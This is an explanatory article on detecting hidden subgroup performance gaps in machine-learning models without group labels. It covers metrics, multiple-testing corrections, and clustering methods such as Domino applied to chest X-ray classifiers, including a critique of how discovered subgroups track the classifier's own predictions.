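# Detecting subgroup performance differences in AI models without group labels

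## What it means to look for subgroup differences without labels

A machine-learning model that does well on average can do badly for some of the people or inputs it handles. Speech recognizers, for example, make more errors on minority accents. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study *Gender Shades*, which *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) calls a landmark, showed that vision systems for recognizing gender made unusually many errors on images of black women. When the test data show who belongs to which group, an auditor can simply measure the model on each group and compare the results. Often nobody has recorded that information, so auditors have to look for differences some other way.

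A *subgroup* is a set of examples or people that share a characteristic, which many technical papers call a "slice". A *group label* is a recorded value, such as a patient's sex or a taxpayer's race, that places an example in a subgroup. A *performance gap* is the difference in a metric between a subgroup and either everyone else or the average.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose we use a model to detect a disease in scans of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have it. A confusion table sorts the patients by their true condition and by the model's prediction.

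| | Model flags the disease | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Disease absent | 50 | 750 | 800 |

The *error rate* is the share of wrong predictions, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions, 90%. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients the model flags (150 of 200, or 75%), and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it does not flag (750 of 800, or about 94%). The false negative rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 100% minus specificity. All of these depend on a threshold, because most models output a score and someone has to choose the score at which a patient is flagged. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly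 chosen healthy one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

For error rates, the gap is the rate inside the subgroup minus the rate outside it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same comparison, but counts a model as underperforming on a subgroup only if the difference exceeds a set threshold, which was 10 points of accuracy in its experiments. The choice of comparison matters for large subgroups. If a subgroup makes up half the data, a gap of 4 points against everyone else is a gap of only 2 points against the overall average, because that average includes the subgroup.

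The choice of metric matters more. If a model has the sensitivity and specificity given in the table in two hospital wards, its accuracy is 82.5% in a ward where 60% of patients are ill and about 92% in one where 10% are ill. The nine-point gap comes only from the difference in how many patients are ill. For this reason, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, report sensitivity, specificity and AUROC alongside accuracy. This only partly solves the problem. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that true and false positive rates also vary with the frequency of the outcome if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies in each subgroup.

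### Why labels are missing

Tomar (2025) writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. In medicine, Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% with socioeconomic information. In other settings, law or policy restricts collection, as it often does for the US tax authority.

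In other cases, no one has identified the subgroup yet. d'Eon and colleagues found that a popular classifier that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and was trained on English data, consistently rated Spanish reviews as negative. The review dataset had texts and ratings but no language field, so comparing results across existing labels would have missed the problem.

### Why a search needs limits

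An auditor without labels who searches for the set of examples on which an imperfect model does worst will always find one, because the examples it got wrong form such a set. The 100 patients whom the model in the table got wrong have a 100% error rate, against 0% for everyone else, but this gap shows only that the model makes mistakes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They liken this to overfitting, in which a rule fits chance patterns in one dataset and fails on the next.

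An audit therefore needs a limit on what counts as a subgroup, and that limit can't be based on the errors themselves. If the limit is too strict, the audit can miss real differences. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that gives positive decisions only to black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and sex are equally common, men and women each get positive decisions half the time, and so do black and white people. Separate audits by sex and by race would find no difference, even though black women never get a positive decision.

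They allow many subgroups, but only from a structured class. An auditor can form on the order of 2^*d* subgroups by combining *d* yes/no attributes. A dataset of order *d*/ε² is enough to estimate to within ε, for every subgroup at once, the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and misclassified. The data requirement therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. If any subset of *n* examples can be a subgroup, there are 2^*n* subgroups, and the requirement becomes *n*/ε² examples, which is always more than the *n* available. Eyuboglu and colleagues also require a subgroup to be coherent, meaning that its members are united by a concept a person can understand. The set of all errors usually fails that condition.

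### A bound that needs no labels

One result holds for every subgroup, including those nobody has thought of. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that we can put an upper limit on a subgroup's loss without knowing who is in it, as long as we have a lower limit *a* on its share of the data. Loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

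The simplest form of the idea is to rank all examples by loss and average the losses of the highest fraction *a*. No subgroup that makes up at least that fraction of the data can have a higher average loss, because these are the highest losses and adding more examples cannot raise their average. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) used a looser version, which reweights the data to make the average loss as high as possible within a distance from the original distribution that depends on *a*. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Alpha and Prejudice* that the average over the highest fraction lies between the true worst subgroup loss and the 2018 limit.

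For the model with 10% error, the plain bound on the error rate in subgroups of at least half the data is 20%, since all 100 errors could fall among 500 patients. The 2018 version gives 40%. The plain bound rises to 50% for subgroups of at least a fifth of the data, and to 100% for subgroups of at least a tenth, where it no longer limits the error rate.

These numbers depend only on the overall error rate and on *a*. Two models with the same overall error rate therefore have the same bound, even if one model's errors all fall on one town and the other's fall at random. So for right-or-wrong errors, the bound is not evidence that anyone is worse off. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) similarly found that training to guard against the worst reweighting of classification errors ends up much like ordinary training, and it describes the approach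 as too pessimistic.

Graded losses carry more information because they separate confident mistakes from near misses. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when everyone in a subgroup has the same loss, and loose when a subgroup that does well overall contains a small tail of very bad cases. The highest-loss examples may not come from a disadvantaged group. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the highest-loss Amazon reviews, almost all were mislabelled, such as a complaint about a wasted purchase with a four- or five-star rating.

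The bound is more useful for ruling out high subgroup error rates. If a model errs on 1% of cases, no subgroup holding a fifth of the cases can have an error rate above 5%, which is low enough for some purposes. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead compute the smallest subgroup size at which the worst case is still acceptable. They also make the bound less pessimistic by considering only subgroups that can be defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race, which must be on record. The auditor estimates the average loss for each combination of attributes, then averages the worst fraction of those estimates, which reduces the effect of chance errors on individual cases.

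### What auditors use in place of labels

To find a difference, and not only put an upper limit on its size, an auditor needs a substitute for the missing label. The auditor can cluster examples by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent inputs, with similar inputs close together. Each cluster is then a *discovered subgroup*, one produced by an algorithm rather than defined in advance by a person. The auditor can also estimate the label from a *proxy*, an observed variable such as a surname or an address. A third method is to change one cue in the input, such as the name in a request to a chatbot, and keep everything else fixed, so that any systematic change in the output comes from the cue. A fourth is to test many recorded properties of the inputs, or many features inside the model, for a link with errors or other behaviour.

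Each of these relies on an assumption, such as that clusters correspond to something real or that surnames track race closely enough. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that a weak proxy can make a bias look larger or smaller than it is. But auditors cannot avoid assumptions altogether. Dong and Wang (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that problems of algorithmic fairness are largely intractable with neither assumptions nor demographic information.

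All four approaches also tend to produce many *candidates*, meaning subgroups, properties, features or directions that an auditor tests for a difference. Testing many candidates creates a statistical problem regardless of how good the substitute is.

### How chance produces gaps

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test items, and half the items have a property unrelated to the errors, such as an even serial number. On average, each half will contain 50 errors, but the split is rarely exactly even, and the error rates of the two halves typically differ by a percentage point or two.

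A *p-value* measures how unusual a gap would be under chance alone. One way to compute it is to reassign the property's yes/no values across the items in every possible way, keeping the group sizes the same. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so if 3% do, it is 0.03. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses this method for comparison with its own. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which here takes a gap of about 3.7 points. A p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not measure how much the gap matters.

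If the auditor tests 40 such properties, all irrelevant and independent of one another, each has a 5% chance of passing, so two will pass on average. The chance that none passes is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a model that has none. The largest gap won't look trivial, either. Its median is about 4.5 points, which means roughly 61 errors in one half and 39 in the other, or error rates near 12% and 8%. If each property applied to only 50 items, the median largest gap would be about 10 points, because error rates vary more by chance in small groups.

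Real audits show the same inflation. Tomar tested whether a fairness adjustment had hurt some combination of race and sex more than the population as a whole, across about a dozen groups with a median size of 161 people. The hardest-hit group lost a median of 7.6 points more accuracy than the population, but two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed already produced 5.6 points on the same measure. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found the same problem in widely used software, where common summaries of disparity across groups ignore sampling noise and so exaggerate the gaps.

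### Correcting for many candidates

The *familywise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level by dividing that level by the number of tests. With 40 candidates and a level of 0.05, a candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.00125, which requires a gap of about 6.1 points in the example above.

This is strict, and an auditor who plans to investigate every finding may accept a few false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. When no candidate has a true gap, every finding is false, and the FDR equals the chance of reporting any false finding. Otherwise the FDR is lower, so limiting it allows more findings.

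Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a limit, which is its rank times the chosen FDR, divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then reports that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value. The table applies both corrections to ten p-values, with Bonferroni at 0.05 and Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10.

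| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With no correction, four candidates pass at 0.05. Bonferroni keeps one. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three, partly because its level is more lenient; at 0.05 it would keep two. The fourth candidate misses its limit by 0.001. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the candidate with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every candidate that has a smaller p-value, even one over its own limit. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.035 and 0.039, all four candidates would have passed, although 0.035 is over the third limit.

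An FDR of 10% is an average over many audits, so any single list of findings may contain a higher share of false ones, or none. According to *Bon-EV*, a paper on multiple testing in genetics, the guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively correlated. Tests of overlapping subgroups are rarely independent because the subgroups share members. In the fairness literature, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among the subgroups an audit flags.

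### Holdout sets and power

Corrections work when the auditor can count the tests, which is hard when a person has browsed the data for patterns or when an algorithm, such as clustering, has used the data to form the candidates. The usual safeguard is to split the data beforehand. The auditor looks for candidates in a *discovery set*, fixes their definitions, and then measures their gaps again in a *holdout set* that was not used in the search. An irrelevant property that ranked first by chance has an expected gap of zero in the holdout set. A real gap should reappear, though it will often be smaller, because the search tends to select candidates whose gaps were enlarged by chance. The safeguard weakens if the auditor reuses the same holdout set each time a candidate fails, because the holdout set then becomes part of the search.

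Every protection against false findings reduces *power*, the probability that an audit detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose that for one of the 40 properties in the example, the true error rate is 12.5% with the property and 7.5% without it. Standard approximations give the following figures for three ways of running the audit.

| Rule, with 1,000 items and 40 candidates | Chance of a false finding when no gap exists | Chance of detecting the 5-point gap |
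|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | 87% | 75% |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 5% | 28% |
| p below 0.05 in one half of the data, then again in the other half, in the same direction | 5% | 21% |

The Bonferroni correction does somewhat better than splitting the data because it uses all 1,000 items for every test, but only if the auditor chose the 40 properties before looking at any errors.

Gaps are even harder to detect in small subgroups. If the property applies to only 50 of the 1,000 items, even a single uncorrected test detects a 5-point gap less than a quarter of the time. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* reports this problem in medical data, where small subpopulations and rare outcomes made the estimates imprecise and may have left too little power to detect differences. If an audit of this size finds no gap, the model may still perform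 differently across subgroups, so a reader can judge the result only if the auditor states how large a gap the audit could have detected.

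## Chest X-rays: finding hidden patient groups by clustering

A single diagnosis often covers several kinds of case. Lung cancer, for example, includes solid and subsolid tumours, and a model can do well on lung cancer overall while missing one of these types. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem *hidden stratification*. It arises when a dataset contains unrecognized subsets of cases.

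### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The most serious example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on CXR-14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of cases had a drain, the overall figure mainly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

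A drain is an example of a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data and that a model can use instead of signs of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a classifier trained on CheXpert, another large X-ray dataset. The classifier's AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Seah, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2021) did not find this problem in a commercial model trained to detect up to 124 findings. Its AUROC did not fall more than their margin of 0.05 below its overall value in any pneumothorax subgroup, with or without drains.

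A radiologist had happened to notice the drains, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering. They ran k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of compact clusters, on the classifier's internal values for the pneumothorax images, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. The model for that dataset did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on abnormalities in general (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.91), but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, too small a difference to reveal the problem.

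They also checked how much accuracy varies between arbitrary groups. Using a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 categories, each containing five known subclasses, they randomly shuffled the subclass labels. The variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so about a third of it remained.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used clustering to explain a known gap between how well pneumothorax classifiers perform on men and on women, which persists even after training on equal numbers of each. They clustered X-rays with and without pneumothorax separately. Among X-rays with pneumothorax, chest drains were unusually rare in the cluster where the classifier performed worst, or unusually common in the one where it performed best. Among X-rays without pneumothorax, the pattern was reversed.

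The model scores imply this direction, since the classifier was more confident whenever a drain was visible, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain. When the researchers equalized drains between the sexes in the test set, the gap in AUROC was no longer significant. The data recorded patients' sex but not the presence of drains, which accounted for most of the gap.

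They repeated the analysis for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how often ECG cables appeared. They then labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst cluster and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the worst cluster and 99% of the best. Because of the clustering, they had to label only 400 images instead of the whole dataset.

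### How Domino forms subgroups

Bissoto and colleagues wanted to know whether clustering could become a routine check on medical models. They used a simplified version of Domino, a method Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. It has three steps.

1. **Embed the images.** An outside model, CLIP, turns each X-ray into an embedding. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, so images that people would describe in similar words tend to lie close together.
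2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Principal component analysis replaces the embedding with a shorter list of numbers that keeps most of the variation. The original version keeps 128.
3. **Fit a mixture model.** The model treats the data as a blend of hidden subgroups. Each subgroup has a size, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings and a typical pattern of predictions from the classifier under audit. The algorithm estimates how likely each image is to belong to each subgroup, updates the subgroups to match, and repeats.

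The simplified version looks for the subgroups that make this quantity as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here *i* indexes the images and *j* indexes the subgroups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in subgroup *j*, zᵢ is the reduced embedding of image *i*, and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction for it. The weight γ (gamma) controls how much the predictions count relative to the embeddings.

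Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the images in one subgroup and 10% in another of equal size. With γ at 1, a flag favours the first subgroup by 9 to 1. With γ at 10, the value Bissoto and colleagues used, the ratio is 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. A large γ is needed because the 128 embedding dimensions can together produce ratios of millions to one. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tried adding each example's loss to its embedding, but found that this often missed underperforming subgroups, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

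Domino's original objective has one more factor, P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ, for the true label. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* suggests that treating labels and predictions as separate variables produces subgroups with one type of error, such as all false positives. The original method also starts each subgroup from a single cell of the confusion table. It therefore comes close to grouping examples by their errors alone, and the embeddings are the main thing preventing this.

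Bissoto and colleagues left the true labels out of the clustering so that a hospital could assign new patients to subgroups before anyone knew their diagnosis. Without those labels, the clustering cannot group patients directly by the model's errors, but it can still group them by the model's predictions.

The choice of γ matters for the same reason. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried a range of values in an earlier conference paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). For each value, they measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups, and "purity", which is how far the members of a subgroup share a known attribute. As γ rose, the gap widened before purity fell sharply, and they chose the value just before that fall. They therefore picked the setting partly because it gave a large gap.

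### Fifteen subgroups of X-rays

The 2026 study used CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with 223,228 X-rays and unusually rich metadata. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier on 178,684 images to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They fitted the mixture model on 22,263 validation images (the discovery set), with the number of subgroups fixed at 15, then assigned 22,281 test images (the holdout set) to those subgroups.

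On the test images, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.94 and an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers compared the 15 discovered subgroups, numbered A0 to A14, with 17 subgroups defined by metadata such as age, sex, race, other diagnoses and the direction of the X-ray beam.

| | Discovered subgroups | Metadata subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per subgroup | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
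| Share with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Significant accuracy gaps | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Significant sensitivity gaps | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

These ranges come from the results for individual subgroups. The abstract gives slightly different accuracy ranges, 0.61 to 0.90 for discovered subgroups and 0.80 to 0.94 for metadata subgroups. The significance tests compare each subgroup with all other images and apply a Bonferroni correction. Specificity also differed significantly in 10 of the 15 discovered subgroups. The specificity results for metadata subgroups are less reliable, because the published values for patients with edema (0.10) and lung lesions (0.03) cannot be right. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, and these two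 groups have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92.

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposes larger performance gaps than metadata does. They acknowledge that differences between groups in the proportion of patients who are ill may explain some of the spread in accuracy, but argue that these differences cannot explain all of it, because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also vary.

### How much of the gap comes from the model's own output

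Subgroup A5 has the lowest accuracy, 0.61, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. The classifier flags nearly everyone in A5, so it is right about almost all the ill patients and wrong about almost all the healthy ones. Its accuracy is therefore close to the share of A5 patients who are ill, which is 61%.

A method that groups images partly by prediction will tend to produce such a subgroup whether or not its members have anything else in common. The figures for the full test set imply that the classifier flags about 12% of images and is correct on roughly 58% of those and 91% of the rest. Splitting the test set by the classifier's answer, with no clustering, would therefore produce a slightly wider accuracy gap than the one between the best and worst discovered subgroups.

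If a hidden feature were causing the classifier to flag healthy people in A5, flags there should be wrong more often than flags elsewhere. But 61% of the flags in A5 are correct, about the same as for flags overall.

Sensitivity and specificity do not avoid the problem, because they measure the share of ill patients the classifier flags and the share of healthy patients it does not. Among flagged images alone, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0 for any model. AUROC also falls, because the threshold has already removed the easiest comparisons. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.86, with the threshold set where specificity is 0.94. Sensitivity would then be 0.49, close to the real 0.47, and the AUROC among flagged images would be only about 0.69. In A5 the AUROC is 0.67, with a margin of error of 0.03. This was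 the only significant AUROC gap in the study.

The Bonferroni correction and the separate test set protect against gaps that arise by chance, so they do not help here. Grouping images by the model's predictions produces a gap in every new dataset where the model is wrong more often on flagged images than on unflagged ones.

Two other results point to the same cause. Bissoto and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same classifier predictions but replaced the CLIP embeddings with ones from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The worst subgroup in this analysis, B2, closely resembles A5, with an accuracy of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67.

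The 2025 paper also covered skin lesions, with γ set to 50, and reported a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of only 5%. For accuracy to be that low, the classifier must have flagged about 95% of the benign lesions as malignant. Malignant lesions are rare, so most flagged lesions are benign, and a subgroup made up of flagged images will have very low accuracy.

Without A5, the discovered subgroups range from 0.76 to 0.92, a spread of 16 points, against 15 for the metadata subgroups. We can also roughly correct for how often the classifier flags images in each subgroup. From the published figures, we can work out the share of a subgroup's images that are flagged, and then what its accuracy would be if flags were right 58% of the time and other predictions 91% of the time, as in the full test set. Any difference between that and the subgroup's actual accuracy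 shows that membership gives information about accuracy beyond what we can infer from the prediction.

| Subgroup | Description by Bissoto and colleagues | Share flagged | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 98% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 28% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| A2 | Side views, otherwise unknown | 12% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
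| A0 | Men with high body mass index | 5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| A7 | Back-to-front views, otherwise unknown | 7% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Fourteen of the 15 subgroups range from about 5 points below expectation (A9) to 3 above. The other, A10, can't be placed because the published figures are rounded. The same calculation puts the 15 metadata subgroups with usable figures between about 4 points below expectation and 5 above. Each estimate could be off by a point or two, and a proper analysis would use the scores of individual images. But on these numbers, most of the 31-point spread comes from conditioning on the classifier's output, and the differences that clustering adds are no larger than those metadata already shows.

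*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google and two US universities, recommends adjustments of this general kind. It suggests that auditors state their causal assumptions and control for differences between subgroups, for example by weighting the performance estimates. A simple baseline would also help, such as the one Eyuboglu and colleagues included, which groups examples by their cell in the confusion matrix and ignores the embeddings. It sometimes beat Domino on subgroups created by shortcuts.

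The clusters in Olesen and colleagues' study probably also track the classifier's output, since they come from its internal values. The study's conclusions are better supported because they rely on separate human labels for drains and cables.

### Smaller subgroups vary more

The discovered subgroups are also much smaller than most of the metadata subgroups, so chance affects their results more. The 2025 paper measured the gap as the highest subgroup accuracy minus the lowest, a measure that *De-biasing "bias" measurement* found to exaggerate disparities. Reviewers of the 2025 paper asked for subgroup sizes and significance tests, and the 2026 study reports both.

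Chance explains only a small part of the 31-point spread. If 15 subgroups of equal size all had a true accuracy of 0.87, the best and worst would typically differ by about 3 points in a test set this large. Chance matters more for the corrected differences, which are smaller. A9 and A2 fall 5 and 4 points below expectation, each with a margin of error of about 3 points, which would be wider if we accounted for having picked these two out of 15 subgroups.

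Group size would also affect the comparison even with unlimited data. Splitting patients into men and women averages over all their other differences, while 15 narrow groups can separate some of those differences. A fairer test would compare the discovered subgroups with similarly sized groups defined by combinations of metadata, such as older women X-rayed from the side.

### What the members have in common

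To find out what each subgroup contains, Bissoto and colleagues built *metadata profiles*. They compared the images in each subgroup with all the others on every recorded attribute, using a chi-square test for categories and a t-test for quantities such as age. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5% across all pairs of subgroup and attribute.

With this many images, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so they kept only attributes with a standardized difference of at least 0.3. For a category, a difference of 0.3 means, for example, that about 50% of images inside the subgroup belong to it, compared with 35% outside.

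The way the X-ray was taken had the strongest associations with the subgroups. Side and frontal views mostly fell into separate subgroups, as did images taken with the beam passing front to back and back to front. Beam direction matters for this diagnosis because a front-to-back image makes the heart look larger. Sex had a mild association with five subgroups. Only three of 12 other medical findings had any association that passed both tests. Edema had the most, with seven subgroups.

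Metadata was not an input to the clustering, so these associations are evidence that the clusters correspond to something real. The "positive predictions" in the profiles of A5 and A10 are not such evidence, because predictions were an input. Testing whether clusters differ in the features used to form them is a well-known error in cell biology, which a later section covers. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown".

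The subgroup profiles changed with the embedding. BiomedCLIP produced four subgroups associated with lung diseases, while CLIP produced none. BiomedCLIP also produced a subgroup of older patients, but the link with body mass index seen with CLIP was absent. Accuracy across the BiomedCLIP subgroups ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, similar to the range with CLIP. Two auditors, each using one of these embeddings, would therefore report gaps of about the same size but describe the affected patients differently.

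### Artificial marks and pacemakers

The true hidden subgroups in real X-rays are unknown, so Bissoto and colleagues also made a dataset with known subgroups. They added two marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each independently to 80% of the training images with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without it. Having both marks was therefore 16 times as common in images with cardiomegaly as in images without it, and a classifier could learn to rely on the marks. In the test set, the marks were equally common in both groups.

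Without any information about the marks, the clustering separated the images into subgroups with both marks, only the tag, only the lines and neither. The accuracies of these subgroups matched the true ones, including large gaps that an auditor who knew only about the lines would have missed. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong visual shortcut. The researchers note that the marks have a large effect by design, and the test does not show how often the method reports a gap when no shortcut exists.

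Subgroup A10 indicated a possible shortcut in the real data. It had the second-lowest accuracy, 0.76, and pacemakers were visible throughout its images. The BiomedCLIP analysis produced a similar subgroup, with pacemakers and an accuracy of 0.73. Because the two subgroups came from different embeddings, the pacemaker link is less likely to be an artifact of one embedding.

They then retrained the classifier with group DRO, a method that tries to reduce the error of the worst-performing subgroup, using membership in A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. They didn't use the pacemaker labels for training or tuning, so the experiment tested whether a discovered subgroup can substitute for a missing label.

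The gain of 3.2 points was measured on very few images, since only 200 of the test images have pacemaker labels. Even if all 200 showed a pacemaker and half the patients were ill, the gain would mean about six more correct images. The study gives no confidence interval and does not compare the result with retraining on a random group of the same size, which might also have helped. *Beyond Metadata* (Yawen Li and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for finding subgroups in medical images without metadata, and reports that the gains from using these subgroups in training depend on the domain.

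### Acting on a subgroup nobody can explain

Bissoto and colleagues argue that a subgroup can be useful even if nobody knows what its members share. A hospital could send patients in the subgroup to a specialist, monitor them separately or ask an expert to look for what they have in common. Because the method can assign a new patient to a subgroup without a diagnosis, it could also warn the doctor if the classifier had performed poorly on that subgroup. Bissoto and colleagues give A5 as an example of a subgroup that is useful but unexplained.

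For A5, the warning would add little for a doctor who already reviews every flagged image. Judging by A5's margin of error, the subgroup holds about 1,000 of the roughly 2,700 test images that the classifier flags, and those flags are about as reliable as the rest.

The proposal is riskier for subgroups in which the classifier flags few images. A0, associated with men with a high body mass index, has a sensitivity of 0.10, and the researchers suggest selecting patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But in their own metadata results, sensitivity is 0.47 for morbidly obese patients and 0.48 for men, about the same as for everyone. The low figure in A0 comes at least partly from grouping together images that the classifier did not flag. About 7% of the classifier's negative results in A0 are wrong, compared with 9% overall. A hospital that followed the advice could use specialists'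 time on patients whose negative results are no less reliable than average.

The argument works better for differences that predictions do not explain. A1 and A13 both consist mainly of side views and have similar profiles, but their accuracies are 0.91 and 0.85, and about half of the gap remains after the correction for flagged images. A radiologist could compare the two sets and suggest a feature that separates them. To confirm it, someone would have to label that feature in new images and check whether the classifier's errors vary with it, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with chest drains.

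## Do discovery tools find the right groups? Planted subgroups and a user study

The artificial marks that Bissoto and colleagues added to X-rays created *planted subgroups*. Researchers build these groups into the data with a known performance gap to test whether a tool finds them. Others have planted subgroups on a much larger scale, or run a tool on an ordinary model and checked what people conclude from its output.

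These tests use four different standards of success, and a tool can meet one without meeting the others. *Recovery* means a discovered subgroup matches a planted one. *Coherence* means the subgroup's members share something a person can recognize. A *correct description* states what they share. A *persistent gap* means the model also does worse on new examples that fit the description. Acting on a finding usually requires a persistent gap, because the action will affect future cases.

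### How the 1,235 settings were built

Eyuboglu and colleagues published Domino along with a benchmark of 1,235 settings. Each setting consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it and a planted subgroup on which the classifier's accuracy is more than 10 points lower than on the rest of the data. They started with annotated datasets of celebrity portraits, ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second EEG recordings of brain activity. They then altered the data in one of three ways.

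- **Rare subgroups.** They reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class, which left the classifier few examples to learn from.
- **Correlations.** They selected examples so that the target correlated with another attribute, at a strength between 0.2 and 0.8. The planted subgroup contains the examples that break the pattern, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain.
- **Noisy labels.** They gave between 1% and 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

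| | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

To score a tool, they ran it on a validation set and applied the subgroups it found to a test set. For each discovered subgroup, they took the ten test examples that the tool ranked as the most likely members and calculated the share that belonged to the planted subgroup. The highest share among the discovered subgroups is the score, called precision-at-10. A planted subgroup counts as identified if this score exceeds a threshold, which the paper does not give for its main result. Domino identified 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

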